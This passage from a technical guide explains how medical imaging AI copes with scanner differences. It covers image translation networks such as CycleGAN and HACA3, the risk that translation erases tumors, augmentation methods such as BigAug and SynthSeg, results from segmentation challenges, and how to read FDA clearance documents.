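ComBat corrects measurements, but a neural network that takes whole scans as input needs corrected images. Image-to-image translation uses a second network to redraw each scan as if the reference scanner had made it. The new image should have the reference scanner's contrast, sharpness and noise, with the anatomy and any disease unchanged. Histogram matching and stain normalization have a similar aim but only adjust brightness or color. A translation network can also change texture and shape, so it can correct more scanner effects but is also more able to distort the anatomy or signs of disease.

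### Paired training

DeepHarmony, a method from 2019, is trained on scans of the same people under two protocols. Its network receives a slice from the first scan, and training reduces the difference between its output and the matching slice from the second. According to *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), DeepHarmony trains separate networks for the three slice orientations and takes the median of their outputs at each voxel. Scans from the second protocol, the reference, also go through networks so that both sets end up with similar noise.

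Training includes the correct value for every voxel, so moving or removing anatomy increases the error. Like other methods that rely on traveling subjects, however, this one works only for scanners those subjects have visited, and the subjects may be healthier than the patients, as the review *Image harmonization* notes.

CT kernels are an exception, because a scanner can reconstruct the same raw data with two kernels, producing a pair of images from one scan. Yoon, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Network Addresses the Confounding Impact of CT Reconstruction Kernels*, used such pairs to study the prediction of EGFR mutations, which influence the choice of lung cancer treatment. They took an existing conversion network that had performed poorly on GE scans and retrained it on GE scans of 14 patients. They then tested it on 223 other patients scanned on Siemens machines,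 each with a smooth and a sharp reconstruction. Of these patients, 114 had the mutation.

Of 1,158 radiomic features, 20% agreed closely between the two original reconstructions (a concordance correlation coefficient above 0.85). Converting the sharp images to smooth ones raised this share to 40% and the average coefficient from 0.50 to 0.80. The reverse conversion raised the average only to 0.52. A smooth kernel removes much of the fine detail, so the network has to estimate it.

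To imitate data from several hospitals, the researchers randomly chose the smooth version for 111 patients and the sharp version for 112. They then measured how well each feature alone predicted the mutation. The median AUC across the 1,158 features was 0.595 with the mixed images, 0.614 after conversion to smooth and 0.595 after conversion to sharp. Among the three best features, conversion to smooth raised two AUCs (from 0.672 to 0.679 and from 0.641 to 0.681) and lowered the third (from 0.667 to 0.655).

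The rise in the median was statistically significant, but the test compared features that all came from the same patients and often measure similar properties, so the result gives little assurance about new patients. Random assignment also prevented any link between kernel and mutation, so the study does not show whether conversion reduces confounding by site.

### Unpaired training with CycleGAN

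Most hospitals have no scans of the same people on both machines. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced CycleGAN, which needs only a collection of images from each source. A network called a generator, G, translates an image x from collection X into the style of collection Y. Another network, the discriminator D_Y, estimates the probability that an image is a real member of Y. Both train on the adversarial loss

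L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

where E is the average over a collection. The discriminator tries to maximize this loss and the generator to minimize it, so G learns to produce images that look like members of Y.

This loss compares collections, not individual patients. A generator that turned each patient's brain into someone else's could still satisfy it. CycleGAN therefore trains a second generator, F, to translate Y back into X, and penalizes any difference after a round trip:

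L_cyc = E_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The symbol ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute pixel differences. The full loss is

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λL_cyc

and Zhu's team set λ to 10. Each pair of scanners needs its own two generators, so translating between any two of ten scanners would take 90.

### Separating anatomy from contrast

MRI offers another kind of pair, because hospitals often acquire several types of image in one session. CALAMITI, which Zuo, Dewey and colleagues (2021) describe in *Information-based Disentangled Representation Learning for Unsupervised MR Harmonization*, uses T1- and T2-weighted images of the same person:

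1. An anatomy encoder turns each image into a map of the same size with only a few possible values per pixel.
2. A contrast encoder summarizes the image's appearance in a few numbers. It receives a different slice of the same scan, so it cannot pass on the anatomy of the slice being redrawn.
3. A decoder rebuilds the image from an anatomy map and the contrast numbers. Training randomly swaps the T1 and T2 anatomy maps, which pushes them to contain the same information.
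4. A discriminator compares the anatomy maps from different hospitals, which discourages the encoder from using a separate code for each one.

To translate a scan, the software combines the scan's anatomy map with the contrast numbers of a reference scan. All hospitals use the same set of networks. For a new hospital, developers can retrain just the last layers of the encoders, using only that hospital's images.

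CALAMITI assumes that T1- and T2-weighted images show the same anatomy, but some lesions have clear edges on one type of image and faint edges on another. *HACA3* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption and only requires anatomy maps of the same place to resemble each other more than they resemble maps of other places. It also estimates image quality and gives each type of image a weight. In one example, a good FLAIR image (a type that shows white matter lesions well) received 77% of the weight when the target was also FLAIR. With noisier FLAIR images, more weight went to the other types.

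The contrast numbers can also reveal mislabeled files. One scan lay far from its hospital's other scans because its header wrongly labeled it as taken before contrast agent was injected.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model can also translate images. Developers add random noise to scans from the reference scanner and train a network to remove it in small steps. To translate a new scan, they can add enough noise to hide the traces of its scanner, then use the network to produce a clean image in the reference scanner's style.

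The noise can also hide disease. Suppose the image and the noise each contribute half of the total variance, and a lesion differs from its surroundings by 0.3 standard deviations. If the lesion covers 9 pixels, its average brightness stands out from the noise by only 0.9 standard errors (0.3 × √9). A 900-pixel structure with the same contrast stands out by 9 standard errors. The network can therefore preserve the large structure but may replace the small lesion with whatever its training images usually show there. Adding less noise protects the lesion but leaves more of the original scanner's appearance in the image.

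### How translation can erase a tumor

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) warned in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that a GAN can add or remove signs of disease if the source and target image sets contain different proportions of sick people. Suppose half the source images show tumors and no target image does. If the generator preserves every tumor, the discriminator can easily reject the translated images that contain one. Erasing the tumors makes those images harder to reject.

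If the generator keeps the tumors and everything else matches perfectly, the adversarial loss with the best possible discriminator is about −0.95. Erasing the tumors improves the generator's loss by 0.43, to −1.39.

Cycle consistency adds a penalty only if translating the image back fails to restore the tumor, and even then the penalty can be small. For example, a tumor might cover 1% of an image and differ from the surrounding tissue by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the software averages the error over all pixels, losing the tumor adds a penalty of 0.002, or 0.02 after multiplication by λ. Since only half the source images have tumors, the average penalty is 0.01. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why the cycle loss may be too weak to preserve a small lesion.

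The two generators can also avoid the penalty altogether. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) found that CycleGAN hid details of aerial photographs in the maps it generated from them, as a faint pattern that people could hardly see. Similarly, one generator could erase a tumor but leave a hidden signal that the other uses to redraw it in the right place. The round trip would then restore the original image perfectly, even though the translated image that the hospital uses shows no tumor.

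Cohen and colleagues tested the risk by translating simulated brain MRI from FLAIR to T1-weighted images. Half the source images used to train CycleGAN had tumors, while the share in the target collection ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then ran a separate tumor classifier on 300 translated test images. As the target share rose, the classifier detected more tumors in CycleGAN's output, including in images translated from healthy brains.

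A network trained on paired images with a pixel-by-pixel error was the most stable, but it translated tumors badly if its training images contained none. The classifier was only 80% accurate, and translating FLAIR to T1 changes an image more than most scanner differences do. The experiment therefore shows that the failure can occur, but it doesn't measure how often it would occur in translation between two scanners.

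### Ways to reduce the risk

Developers can balance the two collections so that the same share of images shows tumors, ideally of similar size and type. Training then no longer rewards the model for erasing tumors overall, but developers can balance only diseases that someone has labeled. Balancing also doesn't ensure that each patient keeps the right tumor, because the model could erase one patient's tumor and add one to another patient's image without changing the share.

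Anatomical constraints limit what translation can change in each image. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, suggests an extra penalty for changes inside regions that experts have outlined. CALAMITI and HACA3 train on images of the same person, so training penalizes anatomical errors directly. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (Hays, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces HACA3+, a new version that fills in cut-off parts of the head only where another image from the same session shows them.

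These constraints do not guarantee a faithful image. HACA3's anatomy map has only five levels, which may be too few to preserve a faint lesion. *Superpixel-ComBat modeling* found that CALAMITI tended to overcorrect contrast differences between manufacturers, such as GE and Philips. Developers therefore also need to test on paired scans, translating one of two scans of the same patient and comparing the result with the other.

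### Which tests of success to trust

The table lists the usual tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The image looks right | The anatomy may belong to no real patient |
| A similarity score improves | A small lesion may be missing |
| Measurements of one person agree across scanners | The method may make different people look alike |
| Known lesions remain | Unmarked or rarer disease may have changed |
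| Diagnosis improves | The result may not hold for other diseases or scanners |

A common similarity score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for images on a scale from 0 to 1 is −10 × log₁₀(mean squared error). Suppose a translated scan of a million voxels scores 30 decibels. Erasing a lesion of 100 voxels with a contrast of 0.2 lowers the score by only about 0.02 decibels. Still, such scores can expose problems that are not apparent from looking at the images. In a test with 12 traveling subjects, Zuo and colleagues found that CycleGAN's images looked fine but were hardly more similar to the real target scans than uncorrected images. HACA3 did significantly better, and its structural similarity score was higher than that of DeepHarmony, which had trained on pairs of scans from the same two sites.

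Hays and colleagues tested agreement across scanners using scans of one healthy man taken on 116 machines. The next table shows how much his measured brain volumes varied, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Region | Uncorrected | HACA3 | HACA3+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral white matter | 6.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Cerebral gray matter | 5.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Cerebellar white matter | 9.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
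| Thalamus | 3.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Ventricles | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

HACA3+ was trained on images from 132 scanners instead of 21, but the two versions did not differ significantly. Both reduced the variation considerably, though not enough for every use. With HACA3+, the difference in white matter volume between two scanners still has a standard deviation of about 2% (√2 × 1.5%), which is more than people with multiple sclerosis usually lose in a year.

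Scans of a single volunteer cannot show whether a method preserves differences between people. Lu and colleagues came closer to testing this by simulating atrophy in scans of healthy people, each imaged with two T1-weighted sequences on one Siemens scanner. HACA3 gave the most consistent volumes in most of the regions that had not shrunk. In the scans without simulated atrophy, its volumes differed by less than 3% between the sequences in every region. ComBat's smallest difference was 1.1%, for the whole brain, but its volumes for the white matter of the cerebellum differed by 21%. The study did not compare different scanners. The researchers include developers of HACA3 and DeepHarmony.

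Some evidence suggests that HACA3 preserves lesions. Zuo and colleagues trained a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions at one site, where its Dice score was 0.593. At a second site it scored 0.348, which rose to 0.590 after HACA3 translated the scans. Both second-site scores came from the same network and patients, so the gain must come from the translation. But HACA3's training data included images from both sites, and the Dice score depends mostly on large lesions. A count of the small lesions lost and added would be more convincing.

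There is less evidence that translation improves diagnosis. *Development of head-to-head and longitudinal CycleGAN algorithm for MRI harmonization* tested a paired version of CycleGAN on follow-up scans of patients with brain metastases. Translation made these scans more similar to the patients' earlier scans from another scanner. The number of cases that readers judged to have changed did not differ significantly after translation, and the readers were at least as confident. This suggests that the method did not hide many real changes, but it does not show that the readings became more accurate.

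### When to translate images

Translation is most useful when a trained model takes whole images as input and the hospital cannot retrain it. It also suits research groups that want one corrected set of scans for several programs. When the raw CT data are no longer available, the safest use is converting images from a sharp reconstruction kernel to a smooth one, because paired images are easy to obtain and the network mainly has to remove detail.

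Correcting measurements is usually a better choice than translating images for a model that uses only volumes or radiomic features, if each scanner has enough patients. It is simpler and cannot add a false tumor to an image. But ComBat does not suit a single scan from an unfamiliar scanner, as *Neuroharmony* notes. HACA3 can process such a scan, and in Lu's study it processed images that were not in its training data.

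Statistical correction can also be applied to small regions of the image. Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, corrected cortical thickness maps from 58 sites this way. They first reduced each map to 30 by 30 by 30 voxels, which is too coarse for a model that detects small lesions.

If the team can retrain the diagnostic model and has labeled scans from the new machine, retraining is safer than translation because the model still receives the original image. The Moorfields team did this for its second retinal scanner. Cohen and colleagues advise against using translated images for direct interpretation, for example by doctors, without proper tools to verify the translation. A hospital that translates images for its AI should therefore let radiologists read the originals and keep both versions,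 so that someone can check a surprising result against the original scan.

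## Training a model to tolerate unseen scanners

Harmonization adapts new images to a model. Developers can also prepare the model for scanners that were not in its training data, usually by altering its training images at random. This augmentation relies on the new scanner's images falling within the range of the simulated changes.

Suppose a developer varies nine image properties during training, such as noise, sharpness and contrast, and chooses each range to cover 95% of scanners. If the properties are independent, only 63% of scanners fall within all nine ranges (0.95^9). If each range covers 99%, the share rises to 91%. Wider ranges cover more scanners, but they also train the network to ignore more of the image, possibly including signs of disease.

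### BigAug and its nine stacked changes

*When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method now known as BigAug. For every training image, the method goes through nine changes in order, applying each with a probability of 0.5 and at a random strength.

| Step | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sharpening | Strength 10 to 30 |
| 2 | Blurring | Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 |
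| 3 | Noise | Standard deviation 0.1 to 1.0 |
| 4 | Brightness | Shift of up to 0.1 either way |
| 5 | Contrast | Gamma (an exponent applied to each pixel value) from 0.5 to 4.5 |
| 6 | Intensity perturbation | Random rescaling and shift of up to 0.1 |
| 7 | Rotation | Up to 20° either way |
| 8 | Scaling | 0.4 to 1.6 times |
| 9 | Deformation | Smooth random warping |

The first six imitate differences in equipment and settings. The last three imitate differences in anatomy and position, so the software also applies them to the expert's outline.

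The researchers trained networks to outline the prostate on MRI, the left atrium on MRI and the left ventricle on ultrasound. They trained each network on only 8 to 26 scans from one dataset and tested it on two or three others.

| Training | Average Dice score on unseen datasets |
|---|---|
| Random cropping only | 0.498 |
| Best single change (brightness or contrast) | 0.636 |
| Four of the best changes together | 0.749 |
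| All nine changes | 0.800 |
| Cropping only, with CycleGAN translation of the test images | 0.635 |

The stack did better than CycleGAN even though CycleGAN had trained on images from the new datasets. Published models trained on the test datasets, or human experts where no such model existed, averaged 0.914, so augmentation closed about three quarters of the gap.

Combining changes mattered most on a left atrium dataset where the network trained with only cropping scored 0.044. No single change raised the score above 0.127, but four together raised it to 0.454 and all nine raised it to 0.655. This fits the idea that a new hospital's images differ in several ways at once.

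The datasets also contained different patients, so better tolerance of scanner differences does not explain all of the improvement. In the ultrasound task, the researchers inferred each scan's manufacturer and acknowledge that some inferences may be wrong.

### Simulating the physics of the scanner

A generic contrast change applies one curve to the whole image. If white matter is brighter than gray matter, a gamma change keeps it brighter, whereas a different MRI sequence can reverse the order. A simulation based on the MRI signal equation can reproduce this:

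1. The developer starts with maps of proton density, T1 and T2*, or assigns typical values to each labeled tissue.
2. The software draws a repetition time, echo time and flip angle from the ranges that hospitals use. If it also varies field strength, it adjusts T1 to match.
3. It calculates the brightness of every voxel from the equation.
4. It adds an uneven coil sensitivity, noise and blur.

In the earlier 3 tesla example, flip angles from 10° to 25° made gray matter between 26% and 42% darker than white matter. Training across that range prepares a network for protocols in between, but not for a manufacturer's smoothing filter, because the equation has no term for one.

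CT simulation can start from the relation between noise and dose. If a scan has a noise standard deviation of σ and the developer wants to imitate a fraction q of its dose, the added noise needs a standard deviation of

σ × √(1/q − 1)

Simulating a quarter of the dose from a scan with σ = 12 HU requires added noise of 20.8 HU, which brings the total to 24 HU because variances add. The noise should go into the raw measurements before reconstruction. Adding independent noise to the finished voxels gives the right amount but the wrong texture, since the reconstruction kernel determines how noise in neighboring voxels is correlated.

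Software can imitate another kernel on a finished image by multiplying each spatial frequency by W_new(f)/W_old(f), the ratio of the two kernels' responses. As with conversion by a neural network, going from sharp to soft is easier, because going from soft to sharp amplifies noise. If a soft kernel keeps 5% of the contrast at a fine frequency and a sharp one keeps 60%, the software has to multiply that frequency by 12, along with any noise in it.

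Soliman found that a simulated kernel can behave differently from the real one, so developers should compare simulated images with real ones reconstructed from the same raw data.

### SynthSeg and scans of random contrast

SynthSeg does not try to imitate any particular scanner. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained a network to outline brain regions without showing it a single real scan. They used 1,020 label maps, which are volumes that record only which structure each voxel belongs to. An existing program had produced most of the maps, and experts had drawn 20 by hand. For each training step, the software makes a new scan:

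1. It picks a label map at random, then rotates, scales, shears, shifts and smoothly warps it.
2. For each structure, it draws a mean brightness between 0 and 255 and a standard deviation between 0 and 35, then fills the structure with random values from that distribution. White matter can come out darker than fluid, which no T1-weighted scan would show.
3. It multiplies the image by a smooth random field that imitates uneven coil sensitivity.
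4. It rescales the image to between 0 and 1 and applies a random gamma change.
5. It chooses a slice direction, thickness and spacing, blurs the image to imitate the thickness, and keeps only the slices that the spacing allows.
6. It resamples the result to 1 mm voxels and asks the network to recover the label map from step 1.

Contrast and resolution are then useless as clues, so the network has to rely on the shape and arrangement of the structures. The table compares SynthSeg with a similar network that the team trained on real T1-weighted scans, using the same kinds of spatial and brightness augmentation.

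| Test scans | Trained on real T1 scans | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|
| T1, from a training dataset | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| T1, 1,000 scans from seven other collections | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T1, 8 people from another dataset | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| T2, 15 people | Not applicable | 0.86 |
| FLAIR, 5 mm slices, 2,393 scans | Not applicable | 0.78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices, 6 people | Not applicable | 0.76 |

SynthSeg scored three points lower on familiar scans and up to four points higher on unfamiliar T1 scans. Its larger advantage was working on other types of image without retraining. FreeSurfer supplied the reference outlines for most of the datasets, and the researchers treat all scores above 0.85 on those datasets as equally good, so the one-point difference on the seven collections means little. The result in the third row is more convincing, despite covering only eight people, because their scans were outlined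 manually.

The team also tested how wide the ranges have to be. Slightly narrower ranges (means from 10 to 240 and standard deviations from 1 to 25) made almost no difference. Narrowing the means to 50 to 200 and the standard deviations to 1 to 15 lowered the average score by 2.1 points. Retraining the network for each type of scan, using simulated images that matched its contrast and resolution, lowered the score by 2.6 points. For this task, training on a range wide enough to include the new scanner's images mattered more than imitating them realistically.

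The Dice scores do not show whether SynthSeg measures the same volume when the same person is scanned on different scanners. *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs* (2022) later used the same training scheme in a system of several networks.

### M&Ms: heart MRI from two new manufacturers

Competitions provide a stricter test, because the organizers keep the test images hidden. *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation* (Campello, Gkontra and colleagues, 2021) reports on the M&Ms challenge, in which 14 teams outlined the two ventricles and the heart muscle on MRI. The organizers collected 375 studies from six hospitals in Spain, Germany and Canada.

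| Manufacturer | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 75 labeled | 10 | 40 |
| Philips | 75 labeled | 10 | 40 |
| GE | 25 without labels | 10 | 40 |
| Canon | None | 10 | 40 |

The ranking gave GE and Canon twice the weight of the other two vendors. The German Cancer Research Center won with nnU-Net, a program that configures a standard segmentation network automatically, and the next two teams also used it. All three teams altered their training images in many ordinary ways, such as adding noise, changing brightness and matching histograms. None used a method designed to adapt to new scanners.

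Three other teams did use such methods. The Valencia team altered its training images until a classifier could no longer identify the manufacturer. The Oxford and King's College London teams trained their networks to produce internal features that conceal the manufacturer, much as Mirai's developers did. The table gives Dice scores averaged over the three structures.

| Method | Siemens | Philips | GE | Canon |
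|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no augmentation | 0.868 | 0.872 | 0.818 | 0.859 |
| nnU-Net, default changes | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| Winning team | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Valencia (4th) | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Oxford (6th) | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.849 |
| King's College London (10th) | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.846 |

Campello and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar manufacturers. The winning team's score was 5.9 points higher than the plain network's on GE images, but 1.7 points higher on images from Canon, the only manufacturer missing from training altogether. It was 2.1 points higher on both Siemens and Philips, so the gap between those two and Canon did not shrink. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of augmentation, because the winning team combined different network designs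 as well.

The plain network did better on Canon than on GE, so a manufacturer's absence from training does not by itself predict how badly a model will do. However, each of these two manufacturers' scans came from a single hospital, which complicates the comparison. *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI* (2020) points out that heart diseases were also unevenly represented.

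A new scanner model can reduce accuracy even when the training data includes scans from the same manufacturer. The Siemens training scans came from a 1.5 tesla machine in Barcelona, while 24 of the 40 Siemens test scans came from a 3 tesla machine in Montreal, and the networks were less accurate on the Montreal scans.

The follow-up competition, M&Ms-2, had 360 cases from nine Siemens, GE and Philips scanners at three Spanish hospitals, with 160 for training, 40 for validation and 160 for testing, according to *Multi-view Cardiac Image Segmentation via Trans-Dimensional Priors* (2024). *Transforming Heart Chamber Imaging* (2024) says the organizers left two diseases of the right side of the heart out of the training set. A good score therefore shows that a method copes with new diseases, but not with new scanners, because the competition did not test an unseen manufacturer.

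### MIDOG and Camelyon17

The MIDOG competitions test how well algorithms find dividing cells on tissue slides. Pathologists count these cells to judge how aggressive a tumor is. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competitions' aim changed. The 2021 edition tested algorithms on unfamiliar slide scanners, and the 2022 edition tested them on 100 cases of ten tumor types, including types absent from training. The 2025 edition used the same ten types and two more, for a total of 122 human, dog and cat tumors.

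The 2025 organizers also tested algorithms on different parts of each slide. Earlier editions used only hotspots, the regions where a pathologist expects the most dividing cells. The 2025 edition added randomly chosen regions and difficult regions with many look-alikes, such as dying cells. The F1 score combines the share of dividing cells that the algorithm finds (recall) with the share of its detections that are correct (precision). The table gives averages over the teams.

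| Region | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.735 | 0.682 | 0.805 |
| Random | 0.638 | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Difficult | 0.479 | 0.662 | 0.400 |

The share of false detections rose from about 20% in hotspots to 60% in difficult regions of the same slides. A change of scanner cannot explain this increase, although the difficult regions included some out-of-focus areas and tissue folds.

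The winning team, from the University of Warwick, combined three large segmentation networks and reached an F1 score of 0.740. The runner-up scored 0.722 with a single network about one twentieth the size. Where the organizers could switch off parts of the submitted programs, they found that combining several networks raised F1 by 1.5 points on average. Averaging predictions over altered copies of the test image, which three of the top five teams did, raised it by only 0.3 points.

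The 2025 results cannot show how much the scanner matters, because each tumor type was scanned on only one scanner model. The lowest median score, 0.444, was for human glioblastoma, a brain tumor. The glioblastoma slides were scanned on a 3DHistech P1000 with pixels of 0.12 micrometers, about half the size of those from the other scanners, but they also contained only 36 dividing cells. Rescanning them on one of the other machines would show whether the scanner or the small number of dividing cells explains the low score.

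WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for data that differ from the training set, includes a similar test called Camelyon17. A network has to recognize cancer in small tiles from lymph node slides. The slides come from five hospitals, with three used for training, one for choosing between models and one for the final test. Using a separate hospital to choose models keeps developers from tuning to the test hospital. As in TCGA, however, a new hospital can differ in staining, scanners and patients all at once.

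### Special losses compared with augmentation

Researchers have proposed many training losses and network changes meant to help models generalize. *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Intensity Attack for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) compares several methods on prostate MRI from six sites, leaving out each site in turn. MixUp trains on blends of two images, MixStyle blends the brightness and contrast statistics of two images inside the network, and RandConv passes images through random filters.

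| Method | Average Dice | Worst site |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the other sites | 0.798 | 0.612 |
| BigAug | 0.804 | 0.636 |
| MixStyle | 0.800 | 0.627 |
| MixUp | 0.792 | 0.670 |
| RandConv | 0.731 | 0.556 |
| Training on the test site itself | 0.866 | 0.809 |

BigAug had the best average on unseen sites of the listed methods, but it improved on ordinary training by less than a point, compared with 30 points in Zhang's experiments. A likely reason is that Zhang's networks were trained on a single small dataset, while the networks in this comparison were trained on scans from several sites.

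The best method also depends on what the team measures. MixUp had the highest Dice score at the worst site, but its outlines there had larger errors at the edges than BigAug's. The 95th percentile distance from the expert's outline was 22.7 mm for MixUp and 10.9 mm for BigAug.

Another approach gives more weight to the hospitals where the network does worst. After each batch of training images, group distributionally robust optimization updates the weight w of each hospital g according to its current loss ℓ:

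new w_g = w_g × exp(0.01 × ℓ_g) / sum of the same product over all hospitals

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, used this rule to detect COVID-19 on chest CT from four hospitals. They added a penalty to keep the weights from concentrating on one hospital. Their method had an average F1 score of 0.835, compared with 0.827 for focal loss, a common method that emphasizes difficult cases, and 0.804 for a standard loss that balances the two classes.

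The advantage over focal loss is about three of the 308 validation scans. As the equations are written, the penalty does not change the hospital weights or the network's gradients, so differences between penalty strengths may be due to chance. All four hospitals supplied training scans, so the experiment did not test an unseen scanner.

These comparisons favor starting with augmentation, since it is simpler and did at least as well as special losses on average in both the M&Ms challenge and the prostate study. Special losses may still help in some cases. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (2020) found that BigAug's default settings made a network worse at outlining the gray matter of the spinal cord. BigAug improved the network once its settings were tuned, but the paper's own regularization loss still did better.

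### More augmentation or more hospitals

Zhang and colleagues also trained prostate networks on 465 MRI scans from medical centers around the world. The next table gives average Dice scores on the same three unseen datasets for both training sets.

| Training scans | Cropping only | All nine changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 scans from one public dataset | 0.651 | 0.840 |
| 465 scans from many centers | 0.874 | 0.898 |

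Training on the larger collection without augmentation improved the score by 22 points. Augmenting only 26 scans improved it by 19, so augmentation is a good substitute when a developer has little data. It added just two points when the training data were already plentiful and varied. Because the larger collection differed in both size and variety, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from having more scanners.

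Collecting labeled scans from every manufacturer takes far more work than writing an augmentation program. *Deep Learning for Cardiac Image Segmentation* argues that this approach may not scale, because it would require a vast labeled dataset covering every case. A developer can still benefit from adding a few manufacturers, however, and real images contain the effects of proprietary processing that nobody outside the company can simulate. If a developer can label only a few hundred new scans, those from a manufacturer missing from the training data are probably more useful than more from a familiar one.

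### When augmentation is not enough

*AADG* (2022) notes that ordinary image changes have worked very well against differences between medical datasets. But most of the evidence comes from outlining organs, and three situations are less favorable.

**Simulated changes in training may not include the change a new scanner makes.** A gamma change gives all pixels with the same value the same new value, so no range of gamma values can imitate a mammography machine's contrast enhancement, which also depends on the surrounding tissue. Random alterations in training did not make mdbrain's brain volume measurements agree across scanners, and DinoBloom's tolerance of simulated stains did not extend to real blood-cell images from other laboratories.

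**The task may depend on texture that augmentation removes.** Blurring with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation b voxels multiplies the contrast of a pattern with f cycles per voxel by exp(−2π²b²f²). At BigAug's maximum of b = 1.5, a pattern that repeats every 20 voxels keeps 89% of its contrast, while one that repeats every 4 voxels keeps 6%. This much blur preserves the outline of a prostate but removes most of the fine texture inside a lung nodule. SynthSeg goes further and fills each structure with random values, so its training images contain no real tissue texture. The method suits measuring a hippocampus but would not teach a network to grade a tumor.

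**The altered property may be a sign of disease.** On CT, brightness measures density. If software scales a scan from −1000 to 400 HU to values between 0 and 1, BigAug's brightness shift of 0.1 corresponds to 140 HU. That shift could move healthy lung from −880 HU to −1020 HU, below the −950 HU cutoff for emphysema. A network trained this way learns to rely less on density, even though density defines the disease.

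A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose two independent features, density and shape, each separate diseased from healthy cases by one standard deviation. A model that weights them equally has an AUC of 0.84. If the developer adds random shifts to density during training, also with a standard deviation of one, the best weight for density halves. A new scanner that shifts density by one standard deviation then moves the model's scores by 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.71.

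| Augmentation of density | Weight of density relative to shape | AUC on the original scanner | Score shift on the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Extreme | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |

Moderate augmentation removes more than a third of the shift and does little harm here. Extreme augmentation removes all of it, but also prevents the model from using density to find disease.

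### Choosing the ranges and testing the result

1. **Measure how much scanners really differ.** Paired scans, phantoms and stored raw data show the actual spread of noise, sharpness and contrast. For tasks that depend on shape, the ranges can extend well beyond the measured values, as they do in SynthSeg. For a property that helps diagnose the disease, they should stay close to the measured scanner differences.
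2. **Look at the altered images.** A radiologist or pathologist should check images at both ends of each range. If the expert can no longer see the lesion, the label is wrong for that image.
3. **Leave out one whole manufacturer at a time.** With five manufacturers, the team trains on three, uses the fourth to choose the ranges and the network, and tests on the fifth. It then rotates the roles until each manufacturer has been the test set. Scans from the test manufacturer must not influence any choice, even without their labels. The team should also hold out individual scanner models, since the M&Ms networks did worse on a new Siemens model.
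4. **Repeat the test without augmentation.** The two networks should otherwise be identical. Comparing them on familiar scanners as well shows whether the augmentation has cost any sensitivity there.
5. **Report every manufacturer separately, including the worst.** The report should give sensitivity and the false positive rate at one fixed threshold, along with the number of diseased and healthy cases. In Johnny's study, one hospital had no COVID-19 cases in the validation set, so its F1 score could not exceed 0.5 with any method.
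6. **Allow for chance in the worst result.** If a model has a true sensitivity of 85% on all five manufacturers' machines and each test includes 40 cancers, the lowest of the five results will average about 78%. A confidence interval for each manufacturer helps prevent the team from mistaking bad luck for a scanner effect.
7. **Train the final model on all the manufacturers.** The held-out results then estimate how it might do on a sixth. A machine whose processing resembles none of the five could still do worse than any of them, so the hospital that buys it should test the model on local scans first.

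## Reading scanner compatibility claims in regulatory clearances

Before a hospital tests a product on its own scans, it can check which scanners the manufacturer claims to support and what evidence is public. This information is spread across several documents, and a general claim of compatibility may be based on tests with only a few scanners.

### Where to find the claim

Most imaging AI enters the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. New types of low- or moderate-risk device go through a process called De Novo. As *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the FDA reviews each device for specific indications for use. A buyer should read four documents:

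| Document | What it covers | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Indications for use | Images, patients and purpose, sometimes the scanner | FDA database, with the clearance letter |
| Public summary | Tests behind the FDA's decision | FDA database |
| Instructions for use | Supported equipment, settings and known limits | Manufacturer |
| DICOM conformance statement | File types that the software can send or receive | Manufacturer |

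The conformance statement helps engineers connect the software to the hospital's archive, but it does not cover diagnostic accuracy. A model can accept every file from a new scanner and still misread the images.

Press releases can be much less precise than the indications for use. The FDA announced that Paige Prostate, which looks for cancer on biopsy slides, was compatible with slide images "digitized using a scanner", but the indications limit it to one scanner model.

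### Four strengths of claim

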